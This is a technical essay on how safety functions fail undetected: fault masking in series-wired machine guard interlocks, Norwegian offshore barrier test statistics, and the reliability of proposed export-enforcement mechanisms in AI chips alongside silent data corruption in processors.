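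## Guard doors wired in series: how a detected fault is forgotten

A robot cell or production line often stands inside a fence with several doors, and opening any of them must stop the machine before somebody reaches the moving parts. Engineers call the switch on each door an interlock. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current interlock standard, ISO 14119, the machine's dangerous movements can't start until an interlocked door is closed, and opening the door during those movements triggers a stop command.

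In a common design, each door switch has two contacts that are closed while the door is shut and open when the door opens. The builder links the first contacts of all the doors in one loop, channel A, and the second contacts in another, channel B. Both loops run to a single safety relay, which stops the machine as soon as either loop breaks. The relay also compares the two loops and blocks a restart if only one has opened, because a contact or cable must have failed.

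If one contact sticks, the other still stops the machine, but the design relies on someone repairing the first fault before the second contact fails. Wiring the doors in series saves money because ten doors need only one relay. Omron's *Understanding the standards for safety guard switches ISO 14119*, a switch manufacturer's guide, describes the practice as common and adds that many builders and users don't realise it weakens the diagnostics.

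### How a second door clears the fault

Suppose that the channel A contact on door 1 sticks closed:

| Event | Channel A | Channel B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens door 1 | Stays closed | Opens | Machine stops, relay detects a mismatch |
| Someone closes door 1 | Closed | Closes | Relay blocks a restart |
| Someone opens door 2 | Opens | Opens | Both channels respond, so the relay clears the fault |
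| Someone closes door 2 | Closes | Closes | Machine can restart |
| The other contact on door 1 sticks | Closed | Closed | No visible change |
| Someone opens door 1 | Stays closed | Stays closed | Machine keeps running |

The relay treats the circuit as healthy once both channels have opened and closed together, but it can't detect which door switched them. ISO describes this as fault masking in its technical report ISO/TR 24119 (2015). The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical text as *Safety of Machinery* (2024).

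Until the second contact fails, the relay detects the fault again whenever somebody opens door 1 with the other doors shut. The machine then will not restart, which ought to prompt a repair. But operators may discover that opening another door lets it restart, and treat the stoppage as a nuisance they know how to get around, much as the supervisors at Buncefield did with their sticking gauge. A technician who troubleshoots by trying each door in turn will also clear the fault indication at the second door. Similarly, a later self-test in Defibtech's defibrillators could cancel a low-battery warning.

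The relay may also never detect the fault. If door 2 is already open when someone opens door 1, both channels are open and the stuck contact makes no difference. As long as door 1 closes before door 2, no mismatch appears. A cable short circuit to the supply voltage can also cause masking, because it can bypass some of the doors on a channel while a door further along still breaks the channel and resets the relay.

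### Limits on the coverage a builder may claim

ISO/TR 24119 limits the diagnostic coverage that a builder may claim for switches wired in series. Its simplified method counts the doors and how often people open them. The limits use the ISO 13849 bands, in which "low" starts at 60% and "medium" at 90%:

| Doors opened more than once an hour | Other doors | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 4 | Medium |
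| None | 5 to 30 | Low |
| None | More than 30 | None |
| One | 1 | Medium |
| One | 2 to 4 | Low |
| One | 5 or more | None |
| Two or more | Any number | None |

Each extra door is another opportunity to clear a fault. The builder must then adjust the counts for the way people use the machine:

- If more than one operator can open separate doors, the builder adds one to the number of frequently opened doors.
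- If the doors are more than 5 metres apart, or none of the other doors is directly reachable, the builder may subtract one from the number of other doors.
- If masking is foreseeable, for example because several doors will be open together during servicing, the builder may claim no coverage.

The performance level (PL) is also capped. PL is the machinery equivalent of a SIL and runs from PL a to PL e, the strictest. A series circuit can't exceed medium coverage or PL d, roughly equivalent to SIL 2, however few doors it has. ISO's reason is that nobody can fully know how likely the faults are, so weakened diagnostics are unacceptable where the risk is highest.

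One of the worked examples is a production line with five doors. Its only operator opens door A ten times a day to load a new coil of material, and each of the other four about ten times a year. With one frequently opened door and four others, the limit is low. (Ten times a day is more than once an hour only on a single shift. On a line that ran around the clock, door A would join the other four, and five rarely opened doors also give a low limit.)

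Adding a second operator raises the number of frequently opened doors from one to two, so the diagnostic coverage limit falls to "none" and the line can reach only PL c. The switches and wiring are the same, but one person can now open another door while door A is in use. The limit also falls to "none" if a lone operator is likely to enter by one door and leave by another.

A more detailed method takes the wiring into account. If the relay on this line sends changing test signals through the loops instead of a steady voltage, the limit is medium whether there is one operator or several. That looks high for stuck contacts. While the doors are shut, test signals can reveal a short circuit but not a contact that won't open, because a contact on a shut door is supposed to be closed. The higher limit makes more sense for switches with what ISO calls direct opening action, where the door's movement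 forces the contacts apart without relying on a spring. Sticking should then be rare, and cable faults matter more.

These limits began as guidance but are now part of the main standard. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the British edition of ISO 14119, shows that the 2024 revision incorporated ISO/TR 24119 as a normative annex, Annex J. A builder who claims to comply with ISO 14119 can therefore no longer treat the evaluation of masking as optional. The British edition also includes a European amendment of June 2026, which national standards bodies must adopt by December. ISO's catalogue still lists the original technical report as published.

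### Doors that people rarely open

The relay can check a door's contacts only when somebody opens the door, whereas a transmitter runs its self-tests on a timer. On the example line, the relay checks door A ten times a day and each of the other doors about every five weeks. If people open a maintenance door only once a year, a contact can be stuck for a year before the relay has a chance to detect it.

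The standards therefore set minimum test frequencies. According to SHP Online, ISO 14119 requires a test every month at PL e and every year at PL d. The European bodies that certify safety components recommend the same intervals for two-channel systems with electromechanical outputs. Their recommendation dates from 2013 and was still current in CNB/M's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2024).

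Some products need more frequent tests. SEW-Eurodrive's *Requirements for operation* covers a motor drive with a safety input that cuts the motor's torque. The drive runs its more advanced diagnostics only when the signal at that input changes, so users must switch the input at least once every 12 months at PL d and every 24 hours at PL e. At PL e, a machine that normally runs for weeks without a stop would have to be stopped at least once every 24 hours for the test.

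For doors in series, the way people carry out the test matters as much as the interval. Seeing the machine stop is not enough, because one working contact will stop it. The technician also has to check the relay after each door:

1. Shut every door and confirm that the machine is ready to run.
2. Open one door and confirm that the machine stops.
3. Close that door, reset the relay and confirm that the machine can restart.
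4. If it can't, record the door and repair the fault before opening any other.

A technician who opened all the doors in turn and reset the relay only at the end would miss a single stuck contact on any door except the last. The proof test coverage for that fault would be close to zero, even though every door had stopped the machine.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give each door its own safety input. The relay or controller then compares only the two contacts on that door, so no other door can clear the fault. It also shows which door needs repair. For ten doors with two contacts each, this takes 20 input connections instead of two, plus the cable to reach them. A fault on a rarely opened door can still go undetected until the door is next opened, so that door still needs periodic tests.

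ISO also suggests keeping the series circuit and adding a contact to each switch, wired separately to a monitoring device. The device can then compare each door's position with what the two channels did. This may suit an existing machine, but someone has to write and check the diagnostic logic, and an error in it could go unnoticed.

Switches with internal diagnostics test themselves and switch off their monitored outputs when they find a fault. The ISO/TR 24119 limits do not apply to them. Each switch contains electronics, so it costs more than a pair of plain contacts. A builder who chains these switches together also needs a separate status signal from each one, or the technician will know only that one of them has failed.

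A programmable controller can instead log every mismatch and block a restart until a technician acknowledges it. This is cheap where the controller already exists, since it needs mostly software. However, a technician can acknowledge a fault without repairing it, and the log will miss a fault if another open door prevents the mismatch from appearing. For a new machine, separate inputs or self-testing switches are better. For an old machine, a log is worth adding, together with a rule that nobody opens a second door until the first has been checked.

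### The 2026 amendment to IEC 62061

The machinery standard IEC 62061 had no section on periodic testing until its 2021 edition. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), published in March, is the second amendment to that edition. When diagnostics find a dangerous fault in a redundant subsystem, such as a two-contact interlock, the machine must reach or stay in a safe state, and it must not be able to restart until somebody has corrected the fault. A circuit that lets the machine restart after someone opens another door doesn't meet that requirement.

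The amendment allows a redundant system to isolate the faulty channel and keep running for a limited time where an immediate stop would itself be dangerous, provided that the risk stays low enough. To keep the risk low, the builder could, for example, slow the machine or block access to the dangerous area. If nobody repairs the fault in time, the machine must go to a safe state at once.

For a subsystem that has no redundancy and needs its diagnostics to reach the required safe failure fraction, the amendment requires either at least 100 tests per demand, the same minimum as IEC 61508, or a test immediately on each demand. In either case the machine must become safe before anyone can be hurt. A single-contact door switch that is checked only by opening the door could not meet either testing requirement. Each test is also a demand, so there can never be 100 tests per demand, and a stuck contact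 sends no signal to start a test when the door opens.

The amendment also covers diagnostics that are less reliable than the function they check. The draft, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2025), recommended periodic checks of a diagnostic function whose rate of dangerous failure was up to ten times the permitted rate. It called for at least ten evenly spaced checks in each proof test interval, which means at least one every two years if the interval is 20 years. iTeh Standards' *Amendment 2* (2026) lists stronger requirements for periodic testing of diagnostics among the topics of the published version.

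### Modelling how often people open a door

ISO published a technical report on calculation, ISO/TR 13849-3, in the same month. The usual ISO 13849 method relies on tables with fixed assumptions, including a working life of 20 years. IBF Solutions' *The new Technical Report ISO/TR 13849-3:2026* explains that the report provides formulas based on Markov models. Builders can enter their own values for test rates, working life and the likelihood that both channels fail from a common cause, and can model two channels with different failure rates. The report offers an alternative way to calculate the rate of dangerous failures, and all other requirements of ISO 13849 still apply.

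A small Markov model shows why the test rate matters for doors. Let each contact fail at a rate λ, and let people find and repair a single failed contact at a rate μ. If repairs are much more frequent than failures, the door has one failed contact for about 2λ / μ of the time. The second contact then fails at rate λ, so the rate at which the door loses both is approximately

2λ² / μ

Take an illustrative λ of 0.0025 a year, which gives each contact about a 5% chance of failing in 20 years. Suppose that people open the door at random times, with all the other doors shut, and that repairs are immediate unless someone clears the fault first:

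| Use of the door | Chance of losing both contacts in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Opened 2,500 times a year, every fault repaired | 1 in 10 million |
| Opened ten times a year, every fault repaired | 1 in 40,000 |
| Opened ten times a year, nine in ten detections cleared without repair | 1 in 4,200 |
| No fault ever repaired | 1 in 400 |

Clearing nine in ten fault detections has almost the same effect as opening the door once a year instead of ten times, because both reduce the repair rate μ to one a year. If nobody ever repairs a fault, frequent door openings give no protection.

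The model covers only independent failures. If both contacts share one switch, a broken lever can disable them together, and the relay can't detect this because the channels still agree. Even if levers broke only a hundredth as often as contacts stick, the chance over 20 years would be 1 in 2,000, higher than in the first three rows. Builders can reduce this risk by fitting two separate switches to each door, one per channel, but a series circuit can still mask the first fault.

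## Norway's offshore records: how often safety equipment fails its tests

A single plant can seldom check the failure rates used to calculate its PFDavg, because it owns too few devices and they rarely fail. Norway's offshore industry as a whole has enough devices. Since 2002, companies producing oil and gas off the Norwegian coast have sent their safety test results to the national regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil). The regulator publishes the results in a yearly report on risk trends, known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP. The latest, Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), records 644 failures in about 95,000 tests in 2025, covering ten types of equipment on production installations.

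### What counts as a failed test

The definitions come from Havtil's *Krav til selskapenes rapportering av ytelse av barrierer* (2018), the rules for reporting:

| Equipment | Task | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detector | Sense smoke, flame or heat | No alarm signal reaches the control logic |
| Gas detector | Sense leaking gas | The signal for a standard test gas or filter stays below the upper alarm limit |
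| Riser shutdown valve | Cut the platform off from a pipeline | It closes too slowly or leaks too much |
| Wing and master valves | Close a well at the top | They close too slowly or leak too much |
| Downhole safety valve | Close a well from inside | It doesn't close or leaks too much |
| Blowdown valve | Let gas out to lower the pressure | It opens too slowly or not at all |
| Pressure relief valve | Open by itself at high pressure | It stays shut at, usually, 120% of its set pressure |
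| Deluge valve | Release water over a fire | It doesn't open |
| Fire pump | Supply the water | It delivers none at the first attempt to start |

The tenth type is the blowout preventer, which must hold a steady pressure.

A riser shutdown valve with no specified closing time must close within about 4 seconds per inch of its diameter. The industry wanted a second limit of 2 seconds per inch to mark a valve as degraded, but the national figures count only valves that exceed the higher limit as failures. A valve can therefore take nearly twice as long to close as it did when new and still pass every test.

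Operators must report the result of the first attempt to close the valve in each test, so a valve that sticks and then closes on the second try counts as a failure. They send the regulator the yearly numbers of tests and failures, but not the underlying records.

### The results for 2025

The industry has set its own norm for the share of tests that each type of equipment may fail. Havtil compares the norm with an average in which every installation counts equally, however many tests it ran:

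| Equipment | Tests | Failures | Share of all tests | Average of installations | Norm | Installations above norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
| Wing and master valves | 18,101 | 130 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2% | 7 of 84 |
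| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% | 26 of 85 |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Pressure relief valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Deluge valves | 1,940 | 22 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Fire pumps | 5,069 | 21 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8 of 61 |
| Blowout preventers | 2,915 | 16 | 0.5% | 0.6% | None | |

Detectors fail their tests much less often than most valves. The average failure rate can give equal weight to every installation or to every test. Blowdown and deluge valves miss their norms either way. Downhole valves meet their norm if installations count equally but miss it if tests do, because the installations that test most have higher failure rates. The reverse is true of riser shutdown valves.

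The share of failed tests is about twice the PFDavg, because each test comes at the end of the test interval T, when the probability of failure has risen to its peak of λDU · T. A norm of 2% therefore corresponds to a PFDavg of 0.01, the limit between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The norms do not specify T, so an operator that tests more often will meet them more easily with the same equipment. Havtil has noticed that intervals differ between operators but has not assessed the effect.

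Most trends are flat or improving. Gas detectors failed 0.7% of tests in 2005 and 0.3% in 2025. The failure rate for blowdown valves fell from 2.8% in 2022 to 1.1%. The rate for downhole valves rose from 2.4% in 2005 to 4.2% in both 2017 and 2020, then fell to 2.8%. In its English summary, Havtil (2026) sees a positive trend for many types of equipment and suggests that companies have become more aware of how much the equipment's quality matters. But across all types, the share of installations with failure rates above the norm has hardly changed since 2007.

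Failure rates vary widely. One operator's deluge valves failed 5.8% of their tests, and its downhole valves failed 5.7%. Some of this variation is due to chance. An installation runs on average only 19 tests of riser shutdown valves a year, so a single failure gives it a 5% failure rate, far above the norm. If all 70 installations ran 19 tests and every valve had exactly a 1% chance of failing each test, about 12 installations would still end up above the norm, compared with the nine that actually did.

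Averages over many years are more informative. Since 2005, 43 installations have had an average test failure rate for blowdown valves above the norm, although the industry doubled that norm from 0.5% to 1% in 2016.

### From failed tests to a failure rate

Suppose that n devices all work at the start of a test interval of T hours, and that the next test finds x of them failed. Together they have been in service for about n · T hours, so

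λDU ≈ x / (n · T)

If a platform tests its 50 blowdown valves once a year and one fails, the estimated failure rate is 1 / (50 × 8,760) per hour, or about 2,300 FIT. With only one failure, this estimate is very rough, and its 95% confidence range runs from about 60 to 12,700 FIT.

If all 50 valves pass, the formula gives a failure rate of zero, which can't be right. An upper bound is more useful. The expected number of failures is λDU · n · T, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−λDU · n · T). That chance falls to 5% when the expected number is 3.0, so the 95% upper bound is

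λDU < 3 / (n · T)

For the platform, this is about 6,800 FIT, which would mean a PFDavg of 0.03. A trip could therefore still be in the middle of SIL 1 even after a year without a failure among 50 valves. To show by tests alone that a type of valve meets SIL 2, a plant needs 150 tests without a failure, and for SIL 3 it needs 1,500. A platform with 19 tests a year would need about eight years to show SIL 2 and 79 years to show SIL 3.

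This is why companies pool their data. If all the blowdown valves in the Norwegian figures were tested yearly, 36 failures in 3,279 tests would give a λDU of about 1,250 FIT, with a 95% range of 880 to 1,740. That is close to the 1,000 FIT assumed for the valve in the overfill trip. But the yearly totals don't include the test interval, and if it were six months, the rate would be 2,500 FIT. More detailed records go into OREDA, a joint database of nine oil companies by Havtil's count, including most operators in Norway.

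Pooling assumes that the devices are alike. An operator whose deluge valves fail 5.8% of their tests would benefit from using the national average of 1.1%, but that figure would understate the risk to the people on its platforms.

### Changing the test interval on evidence

The designers of a new plant have to borrow failure rates from elsewhere. Vatn, in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, proposes correcting the borrowed rate as the plant's own test results come in. A common way to do this is to treat the borrowed rate as if it were earlier experience of a failures in b hours:

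λnew = (a + x) / (b + t)

Here t is the total time that all the plant's devices have been in service, and x is the number of failures found. Suppose that the designers assumed 1,000 FIT for the 50 blowdown valves and gave this the weight of one failure in a million hours. After four yearly tests, the valves have 1.75 million hours behind them. PFDavg depends on λDU · T, so the plant can keep it constant by changing T in the opposite direction:

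| Failures in 200 tests | Updated λDU | Interval that keeps PFDavg the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 FIT | 33 months |
| 1 | 730 FIT | 17 months |
| 4 | 1,820 FIT | 7 months |

In the first row, the 95% upper bound on the updated rate is still 1,090 FIT, slightly more than the designers assumed. Although the row appears to strongly support testing every two or three years, a cautious operator would wait until the whole plausible range lay below the assumed rate before lengthening the interval. There is less reason to wait before shortening an interval, since a mistake would only lead to some extra tests.

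SINTEF has turned this kind of updating into working procedures. In *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) ask operators to set targets for their safety equipment, compare test results with those targets and investigate the causes when the equipment misses them. Remedies include more frequent tests, better procedures and better training, none of which requires a redesign. Hauge and Lundteigen also warn that the test interval in a plant's maintenance system sometimes differs from the one in its reliability calculation, which means the calculated PFDavg was wrong from the start.

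The current edition of SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) includes methods for updating failure rates and test intervals. A related SINTEF paper, *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals*, applies such updates to groups of comparable devices, such as all of a plant's shutdown valves. This smaller-scale pooling makes sense because one valve would hardly ever produce enough failures to justify a change.

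The procedures leave room for misjudgement. An earlier version of the paper by Vatn lets a plant adjust for failures whose cause it believes it has removed. This is reasonable if the repair worked. But if the plant with four failures decided that three of them no longer counted, it would move from the last row of the table to the middle one and lengthen its test interval to 17 months instead of cutting it to seven. A safer rule is to keep counting old failures until later tests have shown that they don't recur.

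### Field rates and certified rates

Predicted failure rates are often too low by a factor of ten or more, partly because they leave out systematic failures. Hauge and colleagues also blame analysts who are vague about which parts the analysis covers, misclassify failures or overestimate what the diagnostics can detect.

The valve that Summers used to criticise the safe failure fraction had about 380 FIT of dangerous undetected failures, calculated from the analysis figures. As a rough comparison, the Norwegian blowdown valves had 1,250 FIT, assuming yearly tests, which is 3.3 times as high. The manufacturer is not responsible for all of that gap, because the Norwegian test starts with a signal from the control logic, includes the solenoid valve, and catches mistakes in installation and maintenance. The two valves may also be of quite different types.

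With a yearly test, a failure rate of 380 FIT gives a PFDavg of 0.0017, and 1,250 FIT gives 0.0055. Both are in SIL 2, so a plant that relied on the lower rate would overestimate the valve's reliability but still assign it the right SIL. A rate ten times the lower one would give a PFDavg of 0.017, which is in SIL 1.

The Norwegian figures can't settle the dispute between Summers and exida over pressure transmitters, because operators don't report transmitter tests. Until a plant has its own test results, a failure rate from field data is the safer starting point for a calculation.

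### What the test records miss

A valve may be in better condition on the day of a test than it was the week before. The rule about the first closure stops operators from reporting only a successful second try, but a valve may still pass because somebody moved it during a shutdown the previous day and freed it. Hauge and colleagues point out that operators also find failures between tests, for example when they isolate part of the plant for maintenance and a valve won't close. If they repair it at once, it passes the next test. If one in four blowdown valve failures were missing from the test results in this way, the true number for 2025 would be 48 instead of 36, and the rate about 1,670 FIT.

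How operators classify failures matters even more. They use somewhat different definitions of failure for pressure relief valves, and Havtil can't correct for the differences using yearly totals. Test results for blowout preventers on mobile drilling rigs show how large the effect of reporting may be. Rig owners reported 119 failures in 12,416 tests in 2015, and only five in 11,466 tests a year later. Better equipment can't explain a roughly 20-fold drop in the failure rate in one year. Havtil considers the data up to 2015 weak and says that owners have since reported more uniformly, but the totals don't show whether the old figure was too high or the new one is too low. Hauge, Håbrekke and Lundteigen (2019), in *Guideline, Standardised failure reporting and classification of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) failures*, offer the industry a common scheme.

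The figures come from planned and unplanned tests and include few real demands, so a valve that failed in an emergency might never appear among them. Yet some faults, such as an actuator too weak to close a valve against full pressure, show up only in an emergency. Hauge and colleagues suggest using the logs of real shutdowns as test results, provided that they contain the same information as a test. A log may show that a valve closed in time, for example, but not that it sealed. The plant must still test whatever the shutdown didn't activate.

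The records also omit failures that the tests cannot reveal. The estimate x / (n · T) covers only the detectable part of λDU, which is PTC · λDU in the formula for imperfect tests. Watertight doors on mobile rigs are a rare example of hidden failures coming to light. Their recorded failure rate rose steeply in 2025, which Havtil attributes to some rigs adopting a new, more accurate way of checking. The doors had presumably been leaking before. Doors on floating production installations had no recorded failures in 2024 or 2025, which may mean that the doors were good or that the test was undemanding.

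Havtil found another fault of this kind when it audited the Nyhamna gas plant, which is onshore and so outside these figures. It identified a serious weakness in the fail-safe function of the emergency shutdown valves on the pipelines from the Ormen Lange field that could prevent the shutdown system from reaching and staying in a safe state when something in the system failed. An ordinary closure test, done with everything else working, could easily miss this weakness.

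Operators ran 14,419 tests of pressure relief valves in 2011 and 5,028 in 2025. They say the number fell because they adjusted the test intervals to each valve's history and importance, which is what SINTEF's procedures are for. The yearly number of failures found also fell, from 257 to 111. Longer intervals alone should not have reduced the number of failures found much, because the valves would still fail as often and later tests would find the failures. The valves may have improved, there may be fewer of them, or the tests may detect a smaller share of failures.

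Havtil urges caution where there are few tests, and says the industry could do better on several types of equipment. It is also concerned about overdue maintenance. It reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025, and that several installations were behind on safety-critical work. A late test lengthens the test interval T and leaves any failed device in place for longer, but the missing test doesn't count as a failure in the operator's figures. Havtil also warned companies against short-term savings at the expense of safety.

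The regulator chose to collect only totals to limit companies' reporting work and because it thinks they understand their own data best. Reporting the number of devices and the usual test interval for each type of equipment would add little work. Anyone could then calculate a failure rate from the published figures and see whether longer intervals were hiding a decline.

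## AI chips that must enforce rules for years

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. Some researchers and lawmakers want the chips to help enforce such limits after the sale by stopping when they have no valid licence, reporting their location, or blocking prohibited work. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres run by the thousand. An enforcement function in a GPU would be a safety device of the kind described so far. It would be idle while the owner followed the rules and would face a demand only when the chip had to block something.

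Norway's regulator can tell how often blowdown valves fail because technicians test thousands of them a year. Enforcement hardware has no such test record, and its most ambitious forms exist only as designs. The best evidence of how it might age comes from ordinary processors, some of which start to compute wrong answers without any sign of a fault.

### What the chips would have to do

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose hardware that runs only code with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so a fairly simple circuit could do it. They use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that controls an action in this way, and suggest it for drones, robots, GPUs and chemical synthesis. A "meta-contract" would control who may create or change other contracts,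 for example by a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs that the hardware meets its specification. Such proofs would remove many systematic failures, though not mistakes in the specification. They would not remove random failures, because they apply to the circuit as designed, and a worn-out transistor changes the circuit.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more general device, called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read everything that goes in or out, and it can encrypt and authenticate data, so a regulator could verify a claim about the chip's work without seeing all of that work. Its firmware could also hold rules for the chip and enforce them.

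*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the ideal guarantee processor as fast enough for its calculations, secure against physical attack, and open to audit by third parties who may not trust its designers or manufacturers. For a device that has to work for years, the requirements should also include a maximum failure rate, a self-test and a proof test interval.

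*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing two simpler mechanisms in parallel. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, which the owner has to renew. Under a fixed set, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips, so an owner can't join many small groups into one large cluster.

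A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, mentions demonstrations of this method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The method is useful for safety because a fault in the chip or the network can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Most faults therefore make the chip look too far away, and somebody investigates.

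Each mechanism can fail in a way that shows and in a way that doesn't:

| Mechanism | Demand | Safe failure | Latent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The chip has no valid licence | The chip rejects a valid licence and stops | The chip runs without one |
| Location check | The chip is somewhere prohibited | The reply is late or missing | The server records a pass whatever the reply |
| Proof check | The code has no valid proof | The checker rejects a valid proof | The checker accepts anything |
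| Set of rules | Somebody starts a prohibited job | The guarantee processor blocks a permitted job | The guarantee processor lets every job through |

### Products and law in late 2026

Existing tools are much more modest. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

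The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory for chips exported from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, and in mid-November Congress was still negotiating over it as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that argues for stricter rules, quotes the main clauses of the March version:

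- Within a year of enactment, exported chips must have a security mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them.
- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic on-site audits count as one, and so do location signals. The Commerce Department decides which to require.
- Commerce must receive a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first.
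- Commerce may require stronger mechanisms later. By Rehman's reckoning this could be about four years after enactment.

The reporting clause provides for failure of the location check. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 version required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Under the March version, a missing confirmation is itself a reason to report. A trip's controller should treat an out-of-range current from a transmitter the same way. If a location check stops working, the missing confirmation makes that a detected failure, provided that somebody follows up the report.

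The clause doesn't address a faulty mechanism that confirms every chip's location wherever the chip is. An on-site audit could reveal that fault, because the inspector sees the chip. Commerce could therefore use audits as a proof test of the location signals, instead of treating the two as alternatives. The word "periodic" doesn't specify an interval, and Rehman wants at least some inspections to be random or at very short notice.

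None of this would stop a chip from working. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect.

### Processors that give wrong answers

In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported that some processor cores, the units that execute instructions, occasionally computed wrong results with no other symptom, even though they had passed the manufacturer's tests. Most software relies on the assumption that a processor either works or stops, which these cores violate. Google called them "mercurial" and found a few in every several thousand machines.

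Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one case at Facebook, now Meta. A program that decompressed stored files first computed each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. Files that were not empty began to go missing. After a long search, the engineers found that a single core on one machine, core 59, computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The same core computed 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly, and the machine's logs showed no errors.

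An enforcement function could fail in much the same way. Core 59 returned a wrong number without crashing or raising an alarm. The program then skipped a step, and nobody knew until users noticed that their data was missing. If the skipped step were a licence check, users would lose nothing, so nobody would notice the failure.

Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with these defects, which are permanent and come from manufacturing or wear. Later estimates put the rate at about one device in a thousand. Earlier research had expected one in a million because it considered only passing disturbances such as cosmic rays.

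### Slow tests and quick tests

Meta uses two kinds of test that correspond roughly to a proof test and a diagnostic test. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, compared them on one family of processor defects:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | While a machine is out of service for maintenance | Alongside live work |
| Length of a test | Minutes | Milliseconds |
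| Speed | Whole fleet in five to six months | 70% of the defects in 15 days |
| Share of all detected defects it finds | 93% | 77% |
| Share that the other method can't find | 23% | 7% |

The long, intrusive test misses some defects that the quick one finds, because those defects appear only when a processor switches rapidly between test instructions and other work. A test that runs while the processor has no other work never creates that situation, just as a valve test without flow never fully loads the actuator.

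With both methods in use, about three-quarters of the defects would stay hidden for about a week on average, and the other 23% for nearly three months. According to Meta (2025), the slow test covered the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days by 2025, which would cut the average for that 23% to less than a month. As with Norway's valves, the percentages leave out defects that no test found.

A device can also develop faults as it ages. The engineers had one device repeat the same calculation every day, and it gave the right answer for six months before it began to fail. Passing a test on the day of delivery is therefore poor evidence that a device will still work correctly in its fifth year.

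### Faults in AI accelerators

The studies above were mostly about general-purpose processors. Two from 2026 concern GPUs that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used to train language models. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 GPUs with confirmed defects. These are the times at which the defects came to light:

| Time of detection | Share of defects |
|---|---|
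| Tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of use | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. The faulty GPU's temperature, clock speed, memory error counts and status registers matched those of a healthy one, so no existing health signal would have served as a diagnostic. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, some of which failed only on certain operations or within a certain range of numbers.

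In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of live training. The checks slowed training by 0.86% and found 13 faulty GPUs and 18 incidents, 15 of which caused no visible training failure. They also ran the manufacturer's tests, which take hours, on eight faulty machines, and the tests caught two. This understates the tests' general coverage, since all eight machines had already passed stress tests before training. An earlier study found coverage of about 70%.

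One GPU passed every offline test right after a restart, although the same tool had previously found a memory fault in it. The fault reappeared a month later. A restart is a convenient time to run a test, but it may also be when the test is most likely to miss such a fault.

The two studies share several authors and may share some devices, so they aren't fully independent evidence. But an Amazon study, *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, supports the finding about age. It describes machines that start out healthy and begin to compute incorrectly because of ageing and latent defects.

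*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU. Some faults turned a result into zero or infinity, and among the rest, single-bit errors were a minority. An analyst who based a diagnostic coverage claim on injecting only single-bit errors would therefore be testing against the less common kind.

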